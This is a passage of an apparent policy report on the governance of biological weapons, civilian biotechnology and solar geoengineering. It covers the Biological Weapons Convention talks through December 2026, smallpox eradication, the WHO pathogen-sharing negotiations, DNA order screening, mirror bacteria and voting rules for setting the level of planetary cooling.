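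Russia has also objected to how observers take part in the convention's annual meetings. At the December 2025 meeting, members adopted an agenda but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The meeting was planned for three days but ended on the first. Delegations submitted their planned speeches in writing. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that about a dozen delegations took the floor to comment and none explicitly supported Russia.

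It is difficult to say how much of this comes from the war in Ukraine. Russia's objections have mostly concerned procedure, and CBW Events could find no clear sign of what its government wanted from the convention. Iran has held much the same views on technology transfer for decades. But the two countries' ministers met a week before the session of August 2026 and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one. Iran's only paper for that session called for a ban on attacks on peaceful medical and biological sites, about which it had recent grievances. The rivals can still agree on small points. When Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study a text on confidence-building, Meyer joked about the rare agreement, and everyone accepted a revised version that afternoon.

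Voting would remove some of these obstacles, since a majority could create a scientific committee or set a date for a conference. But a majority could not impose inspections on Russia or the United States, because a new treaty binds only the states that ratify it. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States Parties* (2025) correctly argues that the talks of 2001 could have continued without the need for consensus, though the American Senate would still have had to approve any resulting treaty before the United States could ratify it.

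### The American proposal for AI-assisted verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". The announcement was a surprise because American governments had resisted formal verification for more than two decades. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the attention from a head of state. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised the convention's members to worry less about the proposal's details and use the political opening.

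The United States gave few details of the initiative. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, reports that the White House published no plan and that the American delegation submitted no paper on the subject when the working group met in December. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. According to the post, the speakers avoided a question about how AI could be made ready for the task.

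The post is openly sceptical, and its author had expected little from the start, but the later record gives no reason to think it unfair. CBW Events covered the August 2026 session day by day. It describes American contributions on legal wording, donors and a Chinese-backed set of guidelines for scientists, which the United States wanted to remove from the draft, but none about an AI system.

AI could probably help check compliance by comparing thousands of pages of yearly reports with scientific papers, patents and trade records, and flagging any laboratory that buys much more than its publications would explain. Nobody now has the staff to do this. But it would not solve the problem that ended the earlier attempts, because the most important evidence is inside buildings that governments keep closed. Biopreparat's managers controlled what their institutes published and reported. And if the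 United States built the system, Russia and China would have to trust accusations of cheating based on an American model trained on data they could not check.

### The session of December 2026

By the end of August 2026, members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, but no paragraph binds anyone until everyone accepts the whole. The remaining passages include the hardest ones. Meyer had set aside the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting because delegations were so far apart, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as still deeply contested.

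The group's tenth and last planned session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in a video message that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he said the convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a mechanism for cooperation, and a way to verify compliance. The draft report would supply the first two and start a discussion of the third.

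Bencini had told delegates in August that the process "risks imploding" if they failed. Some diplomats were already talking about moving the work elsewhere, perhaps to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons in war. That treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so delegates could discuss investigations of alleged attacks without also arguing about sharing technology. For the same reason, the countries that care most about Article X would have little reason to take part.

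### What the ban has achieved

Biological weapons have not spread the way many people feared fifty years ago, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. No government now admits to having them. In the 1960s the American programme was public and had a large budget, and few people thought this much stranger than having nuclear weapons.

It is uncertain how much of the change the treaty caused. The United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union signed it and built the weapons anyway. South Africa also ran a secret programme while it was a member. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea, both members, of having offensive programmes, which they deny. On this evidence, the ban has not stopped a strong state determined to break it.

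The Biological Weapons Convention has made it more awkward for its members to keep biological weapons, because they have to hide them. A government that hides a weapon cannot display it to frighten an enemy, and cannot easily train its soldiers to use it. Each additional scientist it employs might also defect. These difficulties did not deter the Soviet Union, which could keep tens of thousands of people quiet, but they may matter more to smaller or more open countries. Article IV has also led many members to pass laws against making biological weapons, which allow the police to arrest a private group before it attacks anyone.

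The convention has outlasted the crises of the late Cold War and, so far, the war in Ukraine, and no member has ever withdrawn. This is less impressive than it would be for a treaty with inspections, because the convention requires so little of its members that a government gains almost nothing by leaving. But the convention did make a difference in 1990, when Pasechnik described what his institute had been doing. Britain and the United States could tell Gorbachev that he was violating a treaty his country had signed, and ask to see the laboratories. Without the convention, the Soviet Union would have had every right to run the weapons programme.

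## Civilian biotechnology: smallpox, pathogen sharing and DNA screening

Governments can work together against disease without being able to inspect each other's weapons laboratories, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against smallpox from the late 1960s. Biotechnology was then a small part of the economy. Today the American and Chinese governments both consider it vital to their security, and states find it hard to agree even on how to share the virus samples that vaccine makers need.

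### The campaign against smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. In a speech in May 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy minister of health, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate the disease worldwide. Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, connects the speech with Nikita Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence with the West. Soviet delegates had stayed away from the WHO's annual assembly for the previous ten years.

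Zhdanov argued on practical grounds that as long as smallpox survived anywhere, every other country had to keep paying for vaccination. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from spreading at home in 1936, but travellers kept bringing it in from Iran and Afghanistan. Soviet doctors recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history. The assembly had rejected eradication as unrealistic in 1955 but voted for it unanimously in 1959.

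The World Health Assembly did not vote for the money needed to eradicate smallpox. WHO staff estimated that vaccinating all 977 million people in infected areas would cost about $98 million, or ten cents each. The smallpox budget for 1960 was $190,640, enough to vaccinate fewer than two million people at that price. The estimate left out China, which was not yet a member of the WHO and eliminated smallpox through its own vaccination programme.

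The United States, the WHO's largest donor, showed little interest. It was already paying for a worldwide campaign against malaria. The Soviet Union had no part in that campaign, and Soviet officials saw it as a bid for influence in poor countries. By the early 1960s mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT and the malaria campaign was failing. The Vietnam War was also damaging America's reputation. In May 1965 President Johnson announced that the United States would help to end smallpox within ten years. Manela shows that American officials gave different reasons to different audiences. Abroad they described the campaign as a way to rise above the Cold War, while at home one official argued that disease and poverty were the best breeding ground for communism.

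Rivalry therefore first delayed the campaign and later helped to pay for it. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* reaches much the same conclusion and adds that both countries wanted to show the world their strengths. This is awkward for functionalists because each superpower joined partly to compete.

### Vaccine, money and method

The intensified campaign began in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. The campaign needed more than two billion doses of vaccine, and only the Soviet Union had the factories to make that many. The Soviet government had offered 25 million doses in 1958, which Manela describes as a yearly gift, and later supplied most of the vaccine. The United States provided much of the funding. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988), records that the Americans gave almost all the outside help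 in western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent very large amounts of vaccine to several Asian countries. But the infected countries paid most of the cost, which the Center for Global Development puts at $200 million, compared with $98 million from international donors.

Donald Henderson, an American, ran the smallpox campaign from Geneva. Soviet officials had wanted a Russian in the post because the campaign was their idea. Henderson recalled that the head of the Soviet delegation later told him they had checked him out and would support him fully. When some Soviet vaccine was of poor quality, he settled the matter privately and told his staff not to discuss it publicly. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced testing of samples. Keeping this work apart from the rivalry depended a good deal on Henderson's tact.

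The campaign's method also changed. The WHO at first expected smallpox to die out wherever health workers successfully vaccinated 80% of the population. If a patient would infect five people when nobody is immune, that patient infects only one on average when four in five are immune, and with slightly more immunity the disease dies out. In practice, the vaccine was often weak, and health workers missed the same remote villages each time. *Smallpox*, a medical review, notes that in India and West and Central Africa, health workers gave more vaccinations than there were people in the census, yet the epidemics continued.

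Surveillance and containment needed far less vaccine than mass vaccination. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so his team asked missionaries to report cases by radio and vaccinated only the people around each patient. If health workers find patients early and protect, on average, more than four of the five people each would have infected, the outbreak shrinks, even where hardly anyone else is immune. Zhdanov's 1958 report had suggested a similar British system, but the Soviet draft resolution left it out.

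The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO certified eradication in 1980. The campaign had continued through the Nigerian civil war, the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, and fighting in the Horn of Africa.

Smallpox suited this kind of cooperation unusually well. Vaccination work in Indian villages revealed nothing about missiles, so neither superpower had to expose any secrets. Relative gains mattered little because each side benefited directly, whatever the other got. The Center for Global Development calculates that every 26 days the United States saves as much as it contributed in total to eradication, because it no longer has to vaccinate its population or treat the disease.

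Cooperation on health did nothing to restrain the Soviet military, and Soviet laboratories were producing smallpox as a weapon in the same years. In 1971 an outbreak in the Kazakh port of Aralsk killed three people. Thirty years later, a former Soviet deputy health minister said that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused it. Soviet officials never reported the outbreak to the WHO. The eradication campaign also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating once they thought the disease was gone.

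The United States and Russia each hold one of the two last known stocks of smallpox virus. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Sandakhchiev recalls that the laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta worked together amid strong suspicion about weapons. WHO teams now visit both collections regularly to check that the virus is stored safely, but they have no mandate to look for weapons elsewhere.

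### Sharing pathogens for vaccines

Companies need samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to make tests and vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of bird flu because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In response, WHO members agreed in 2011 that manufacturers receiving influenza samples would promise a share of their vaccine in a pandemic. The agreement did not cover COVID-19, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine.

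The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It is a civilian carve-out, since it deals with public health and leaves military biology alone. Its central bargain is the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System, or PABS. An analysis of an earlier draft by the NUS Centre for International Law (2024) and the final text from the WHO (2025) describe how it would work:

1. A country that finds a pathogen with pandemic potential sends samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, and its genetic sequence to a database.
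2. Researchers and companies get access to both, on conditions that the members have still to agree.
3. Manufacturers that take part sign legally binding contracts with the WHO.
4. In a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers aims to make 20% of its vaccines, tests and medicines for the disease available to the WHO as it produces them. It donates at least 10% of its production and reserves the rest at affordable prices.
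5. The WHO distributes these products according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore set aside 10 million for the WHO, at least 5 million of them free. But if the participating companies made only half of the world's vaccine, the WHO would get 10% of the total.

Governments could also block exports. In March 2021 Italy stopped a shipment of COVID-19 vaccine to Australia, and India held back most of its vaccine exports. A contract between the WHO and a company would not stop a government from doing this again. The agreement says only that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary.

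### The unfinished annex

An annex is to set out the details of PABS, and no country can sign the Pandemic Agreement until the WHO's assembly adopts that annex. The agreement then needs sixty ratifications to take effect. Negotiators missed their first deadline and agreed on 1 May 2026 that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). The assembly then told them to report by its May 2027 meeting, or to an earlier special session, according to PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas.

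The main dispute is about how firmly access to samples should depend on giving something in return. Developing countries fear that they will hand over samples immediately and receive only promises. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the eighth round of talks in September 2026 raised the subject of contracts. More than 80 developing countries want the annex to include standard contracts, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports them and accuses the European Union of resisting. The EU's draft, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, defines a participating manufacturer as one that has "willingly entered into" a contract. A chart of the 2025 proposals, made by South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, shows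 a similar difference.

A company that can download a sequence anonymously has little reason to accept terms for using it. But making researchers register, accept terms and wait for access may delay their work by days at the start of an epidemic, when delays matter most. The agreement calls for both traceability and open access to data but does not specify how to combine them.

Negotiators also disagree about which pathogens to include, which laboratories and databases may take part, and who should oversee an advisory group. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the September talks were calm and brought positions closer but reached no consensus. After the ninth round ended on 13 November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte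 bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators had still not reached agreement and planned further rounds for January, February and March 2027.

This quarrel is mostly between rich and poor countries. Great-power rivalry has affected the system more from outside the room.

### The American withdrawal

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO lost its largest donor and cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. China promised an extra $500 million over five years, which replaced only part of the lost US funding but gave China more influence.

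The Trump administration had complained that the WHO handled COVID-19 badly and was too close to China. The complaint about China had some basis, since Chinese authorities never gave the WHO's scientific advisers all the data they requested on the first COVID-19 cases and on laboratories in Wuhan. WHO members can still withhold information they consider sensitive, but by leaving, the American government gave up its vote on rules that might have made this harder.

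The United States still wants pathogens from abroad and has begun to collect them through its own agreements. Under a strategy announced in September 2025, it offers poorer countries health aid in return for specimens and data. Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* reports that an early draft asked for genetic sequences within five days of detection. The duty to share would last 25 years, although the aid was to run only from 2026 to 2030. Kenya and Rwanda signed the first agreements in December 2025. Health Policy Watch's *US Africa Bilateral Deals Steam Ahead* reported then that up to 48 more were in preparation. By July 2026, Public Citizen (2026), an American campaign group, had obtained and reviewed seven of the specimen-sharing agreements.

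Bass, in *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement*, found that the model text does not oblige the United States to share data or specimens in return, or promise the other country access to research based on its material. The American terms do not forbid a country to send samples to the WHO as well, but they effectively give the United States priority, according to South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025). This is a plain case of linkage, because a clinic's supply of HIV drugs may depend on whether its country shares virus samples. Munga and Rosero report that Kenyan courts halted their country's agreement over privacy and transparency, and that Zimbabwe rejected the terms.

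PABS is still possible despite these agreements. Its contracts are with companies, so an American manufacturer could sign one even though the United States is outside the WHO. But a company that can get samples through the American government has less need to sign, and that government could restrict exports in an emergency. If American manufacturers stayed out, PABS would still cover those in Europe, India and perhaps China, but it would have much less vaccine to share.

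### Biotechnology as a strategic asset

The smallpox campaign used a vaccine more than 150 years old that nobody needed to keep secret. Modern biotechnology depends on genetic data, specialised machines and contract manufacturers, and governments worry about who controls them. In April 2025 a US congressional commission warned that China was quickly becoming dominant in the field and recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years to keep up. The United States and China have each restricted what the other can buy, sell or study.

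| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Genetic data** | A rule of 2025 bars companies from giving China and five other countries access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans, with some exceptions | Foreign organisations need a security review before they can receive genome data on more than 500 people |
| **Human samples** | The same rule covers samples from which someone could extract the data | Foreign organisations may not collect samples in China themselves and must work with a Chinese partner |
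| **Equipment** | Since January 2025 exporters have needed licences to sell China certain advanced machines for analysing cells and proteins | In March 2025 China banned imports of gene sequencers from Illumina, an American company |

The best-known American measure is the BIOSECURE Act. The first version, introduced in early 2024, named several Chinese companies, including the sequencing company BGI and the contract manufacturer WuXi AppTec. Its sponsors feared that such companies might pass Americans' genetic data to the Chinese government or help its armed forces. The companies denied both claims. Drug makers warned that many of them relied on Chinese contractors and would need years to find replacements.

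Congress passed a softer version in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. It names no companies and gives the government a year to publish a list. Federal agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a listed company, or hire a contractor that would use them for the government's work. Suppliers get up to five years to wind down some existing contracts. American drug companies can still deal with listed companies in their private business, but those that also sell to the government may prefer to stop entirely.

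China claims sovereignty over the genetic resources of its people. Its 2019 rules and 2021 Biosecurity Law require approval or registration for many joint studies with foreigners. These requirements have a reasonable purpose, since foreign researchers had sometimes taken samples without proper consent, but they also slow ordinary medical research and give officials a way to favour Chinese companies. China's ban on importing Illumina's gene sequencers took effect on the same day as new American tariffs, which suggests that trade mattered at least as much as security.

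Concern about relative gains helps to explain these measures, since a joint cancer study may benefit both countries but help one more than the other. American controls on AI chips have a similar rationale. Even so, the two governments have not cut every tie. The American data rule, for example, leaves a little room for cooperation on disease control, at least on paper, by making exceptions for international influenza surveillance and some clinical research.

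### Screening DNA orders

Some rules for biotechnology, such as screening DNA orders, need no treaty. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Most orders are for harmless research, but a customer might ask for part of a dangerous pathogen's genome. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of worrying ones. If one matches, a specialist reviews the order, and the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for it. The company may then refuse the sale or tell the authorities.

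The difficulty of judging purpose hampers the Biological Weapons Convention. DNA screening partly avoids this problem, because a supplier can ask the buyer what an order is for. It also protects secrets better than an inspection would, because the supplier learns about one order rather than a whole laboratory.

DNA synthesis companies began screening on their own initiative. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen both orders and customers. The consortium estimates that its members, some of which operate in China, account for about 80% of the world market. They pay for the screening and may lose impatient customers to competitors that do not screen.

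Voluntary screening has had mixed results. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, sent disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. In 2025 Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers to correct it, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

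The Microsoft team gave the sensitive details to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which decides who may see them. IBBIS is an independent foundation in Geneva that grew out of work by NTI and opened in 2024. It develops screening standards and offers free software so small companies do not have to build their own. It has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone, so governments or large customers have to enforce its standards by refusing to buy from suppliers that ignore them.

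In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make screening compulsory in the EU. Britain has published voluntary guidance.

If one large country did not require screening, a determined buyer could go to a supplier there. Such a buyer needs only one careless company, so the 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. Other countries would have some leverage, because a supplier in China that wanted to sell in Europe or America would have to meet the standards there, and might find it simpler to screen every order. This would do little about companies that sell only at home. Screening can keep dangerous material from individuals and small groups,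 but it cannot stop a government that makes DNA in its own laboratories.

### The call not to make mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants, and that nobody could contain it once it was released.

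Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. They did not want to stop all work on mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

Critics reply that the danger is speculative and that a broad ban could harm good research. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China has made large mirror-image proteins, has defended work on mirror molecules and distinguishes it from making a living organism. The practical disagreement is about where research should stop. Many steps towards a mirror cell would also be useful for making drugs, so that line may become harder to draw as techniques improve.

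Biologists have paused risky work before. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments, and laboratories complied until scientists at a conference the next year agreed on safety rules. The pause worked because it was short and researchers expected to resume. Meanwhile, Soviet military biologists were secretly starting to use the same methods.

Countries would have to refrain from making mirror bacteria for much longer, but each has a reason to hold back whatever the others do, unlike in the Stag Hunt or most arms control. A state that made the bacteria would have no obvious way to protect its own people and crops, so its rivals would gain nothing by making them too.

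For now, compliance depends on the scientists who could do the work and the agencies that fund them. If one large country went ahead, the other countries' restraint would not protect them. They could cut off its laboratories from funding, supplies and joint research, but this would have less effect on a country with its own large biotechnology industry. They might also not notice in time, because the early stages would look much like the search for a new drug.

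## Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is harder to restrain than mirror bacteria, which each country has its own reasons not to make. A government whose people were dying of heat might see good reason to go ahead, and no other country could opt out of the results. Nobody had tried it on a large scale by late 2026, but interest is growing as the world warms. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a United Nations forecast that warming will pass 1.5°C in the next few years and may peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision.

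### How particles would cool the planet

The idea for solar geoengineering comes from volcanoes. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5°C over the next year or two (Weitzman, 2015, *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*). The gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect some sunlight back into space. Reflecting about 1% of sunlight would offset a good deal of warming.

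Aircraft could do the same by releasing sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, where winds would carry the droplets around the world. Rain washes particles out of the lower atmosphere within days, but in the stratosphere they last a year or more. The aircraft would have to keep flying to replace them. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that temperatures could start to fall within months, whereas emissions cuts take decades to have much effect.

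The particles would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic. Sulphur droplets also damage the ozone layer. Rainfall would change along with temperature, and Lazard notes that climate models disagree about whether it would increase or decrease in some regions. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (the technical name for solar geoengineering), the evidence comes mainly from such models, with some support from volcanoes and the sulphur in ships' exhaust.

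The effects of solar geoengineering depend on where the aircraft fly. For example, cooling only the Northern Hemisphere would probably push the tropical rains south and dry out the Sahel. A summary of the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* briefing therefore describes a globally coordinated strategy as essential if anyone deploys the technology.

### What it would cost

Weitzman uses a 2012 estimate that offsetting the warming expected this century would cost about $8 billion a year. Later estimates are higher, around $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, but even that is less than 1% of world military spending. Weitzman concludes that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could carry out solar geoengineering alone if nobody stopped it.

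A small country or rogue actor probably could not carry out solar geoengineering alone. No existing aircraft can carry heavy loads to 20 km, so a government would have to design a new one, build a fleet and operate it for decades from bases that everyone could see. A scheme to cool only the poles could use modified versions of existing aircraft, because the stratosphere begins lower there. But Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) cites a researcher named Smith, who estimates that even this would require doubling the size of airports such as Anchorage and building new ones in Chile and Argentina, at a cost of about $15 billion before regular flights began. He thinks only the largest economies could afford it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the world's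 temperature.

In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner consider whether private groups could cool the planet with large numbers of small balloons. One degree of cooling would take roughly ten million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, or ten billion launches if each balloon carried a kilogram. A billionaire who tried this could cause a scandal but would not noticeably cool the planet. Those able to act alone are therefore mostly the great powers, along with a few other large economies that might act with a great power's protection.

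### The danger of stopping suddenly

If the flights stopped, the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, and the warming they had offset would return quickly. If the programme had been offsetting 1°C of warming and most of that returned within ten years, the world would warm at about five times its current rate of roughly 0.25°C a decade. Farmers, forests and coral reefs would have far less time to adapt than if nobody had cooled the planet. Governments could avoid this by reducing the flights gradually over several decades.

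A war, an economic collapse or a change of government might end a programme abruptly. An enemy could bomb the airfields, although it would then suffer the rebound in temperature along with everyone else. A government that ran the only fleet could also threaten to ground it during an unrelated dispute.

Spare aircraft in several countries would reduce the danger, because if the flights stopped, other countries would have some months to resume them before most of the particles were gone. But any country with spare aircraft could also decide to cool the planet more than the others wanted.

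### The free driver

Economists usually describe climate change as a free-rider problem. Cutting emissions is expensive and helps everyone, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others, and too little gets done. Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, pointed out that solar geoengineering has the opposite problem. It is so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling can provide it alone, and everyone else has to live with the result. He called this country the free driver.

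Suppose three countries, A, B and C, want 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees of cooling respectively. Each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, so missing by two degrees is four times as bad as missing by one.

| Cooling | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
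| 1 degree | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1.17 degrees (the average) | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| 2 degrees | 2.25 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 |

If each country acts alone, C keeps adding particles until the cooling reaches 2 degrees, because A and B have no way to remove them. C loses nothing, while A and B lose a combined 3.25. When losses are squared, cooling by the average of the three preferred amounts always gives the smallest total loss, which here is about 1.17.

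In this example, the three countries are still better off in total with the free driver than with no cooling, which would leave them with a combined loss of 5.25. Weitzman notes in a footnote that this can happen. But A would be much worse off than if nobody had acted. The example also assumes that every country wants some cooling. If the side effects were bad enough, the right amount for all of them might be zero.

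### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman proposed an international assembly that would set the level of cooling by vote, with each country's votes in proportion to its population. Raising the level would need three quarters of the votes, but a quarter would be enough to lower it. An executive body would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that ignored them, and a court would settle disputes.

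He derived the rule from a different measure of loss. In his model, losses grow in a straight line instead of as squares, and too much cooling is worse than too little. If a person wants the level x and gets the level y, the loss is

λ(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − λ)(x − y) if y is below x

Here λ is a number between 1/2 and 1. Weitzman somewhat arbitrarily chose 3/4, which makes each unit of excess cooling three times as bad as a unit of shortfall.

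Suppose that a share s of the world's people want slightly more cooling. A small increase helps each of them by 1 − λ and hurts each of the others by λ. The gains exceed the losses if (1 − λ)s > λ(1 − s), which simplifies to s > λ. An increase is worth making only when more than three quarters of people want it, so a vote with a three-quarters threshold will lead to the best level. Nobody has to calculate anyone's losses, and the rule still works if people change their minds.

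If A, B and C have equal populations, all three would vote to go from no cooling to 0.5 degrees. B and C would like more, but their two thirds of the votes is not enough, so the level stays at 0.5. This is the best result under Weitzman's measure of loss. Under the squared losses in the table, the total loss is 2.5, which is lower than the free driver's 3.25 but twice the 1.25 under a simple majority, which would choose 1 degree. The best voting rule therefore depends on how badly large errors hurt people, which nobody knows.

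Weitzman admitted that his proposal was almost certainly naive. The free-driver problem is easier than emissions in one respect, because countries do not need to argue about who pays. But his assembly would require great powers to give up the veto that the Soviet Union refused to surrender in 1946. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and Russia about 2%, so even together they could not block an increase in cooling, while China and India together could. A country that lost the vote could also send up its aircraft anyway, and the others would have to decide whether to stop it by force.

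### Exclusive coalitions and counter-geoengineering

Great powers might prefer a smaller coalition. In 2013 Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira used climate model results to study which coalitions would form to set the world's temperature. They found that members do best in a coalition just powerful enough to act, because each additional member with different preferences moves the temperature away from the one they want. Emissions treaties have the opposite problem, because their members want everyone else to join.

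The three countries above show why. If B and C can act together and ignore A, they might settle on 1.5 degrees, with a combined loss of 0.5. Including A would lower the average to 1.17 degrees and raise B and C's combined loss to 0.72. B would gain, but C would lose more than B gained and would want to keep A out. A's loss would be 1 without a vote and 0.44 with one.

A country in A's position might develop a way to warm the planet again, known as counter-geoengineering. It might release a powerful but short-lived greenhouse gas, or something that removes the particles. These methods are speculative, and Weitzman's model assumes they would be hard to use. If they worked, a free driver might hold back, knowing others could undo its efforts.

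Researchers at the London School of Economics tested this idea with a game between two countries that want different temperatures. In the first round, they can sign a treaty to act together. If they don't, each acts as it likes in the second. The possibility of counter-geoengineering removes the free driver's power, but the outcome then depends on how far apart the two countries' preferences are. They may cooperate on a shared level of cooling, agree that neither will intervene, or clash, with one paying to cool the planet while the other pays to warm it.

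Even an agreement not to intervene is not always an improvement. If only A and C existed, their combined losses would be 4.25 with no cooling and 2.25 if C chose. By agreeing not to intervene, they would avoid a wasteful contest but give up cooling that both wanted. Counter-geoengineering could also create a security dilemma, because C could not be sure that A's warming equipment was only for defence.

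### The existing rules

No treaty deals specifically with particles in the stratosphere. States have adopted three sets of rules that come close.

| Rule | What it covers | Whom it binds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on hostile environmental modification, 1977** | Hostile use of techniques that change natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe | 78 states, including the United States, Russia and China | Peaceful use, however much damage it does |
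| **Decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2010** | Any climate geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except small controlled studies | Nobody legally, although nearly every state except the United States belongs to the convention | Any means of enforcement |
| **Amendment to the London Protocol, 2013** | Geoengineering that places material in the sea, so far only fertilising the ocean | Nobody until two thirds of the Protocol's members accept it | Particles released in the stratosphere |

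The 1977 convention, usually called ENMOD, followed American attempts between 1967 and 1972 to wash out North Vietnam's supply routes by seeding clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail. It forbids members to use environmental modification as a weapon against one another if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Its negotiators agreed that "long-lasting" meant a period of months, or about a season, so a hostile cooling programme would easily qualify.

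The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) explicitly protects peaceful environmental modification. If China cooled the planet to protect its own cities and the Indian monsoon then failed, India would have to show that China meant to cause harm. The convention has no inspectors, and a member with a complaint must take it to the Security Council, where China has a veto. France, another permanent member of the Council, never joined the convention.

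The biodiversity decision is the broadest of the three and is often described as a moratorium. It asks governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have properly considered the risks. Members have reaffirmed it several times. However, the text only invites governments to consider this guidance, and it does not specify who would decide when the science was good enough. The decision has probably made public agencies more cautious about funding outdoor experiments, though this would be hard to prove.

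The London Protocol, a treaty against dumping waste at sea, has the most precise rules. Its 2013 amendment would forbid ocean fertilisation except for genuine research with a permit. Fertilisation makes algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide, so it is not solar geoengineering, but the amendment lets members add other methods. They have discussed marine cloud brightening, in which ships spray sea salt to make clouds more reflective. Only a handful of members have accepted the amendment in more than ten years.

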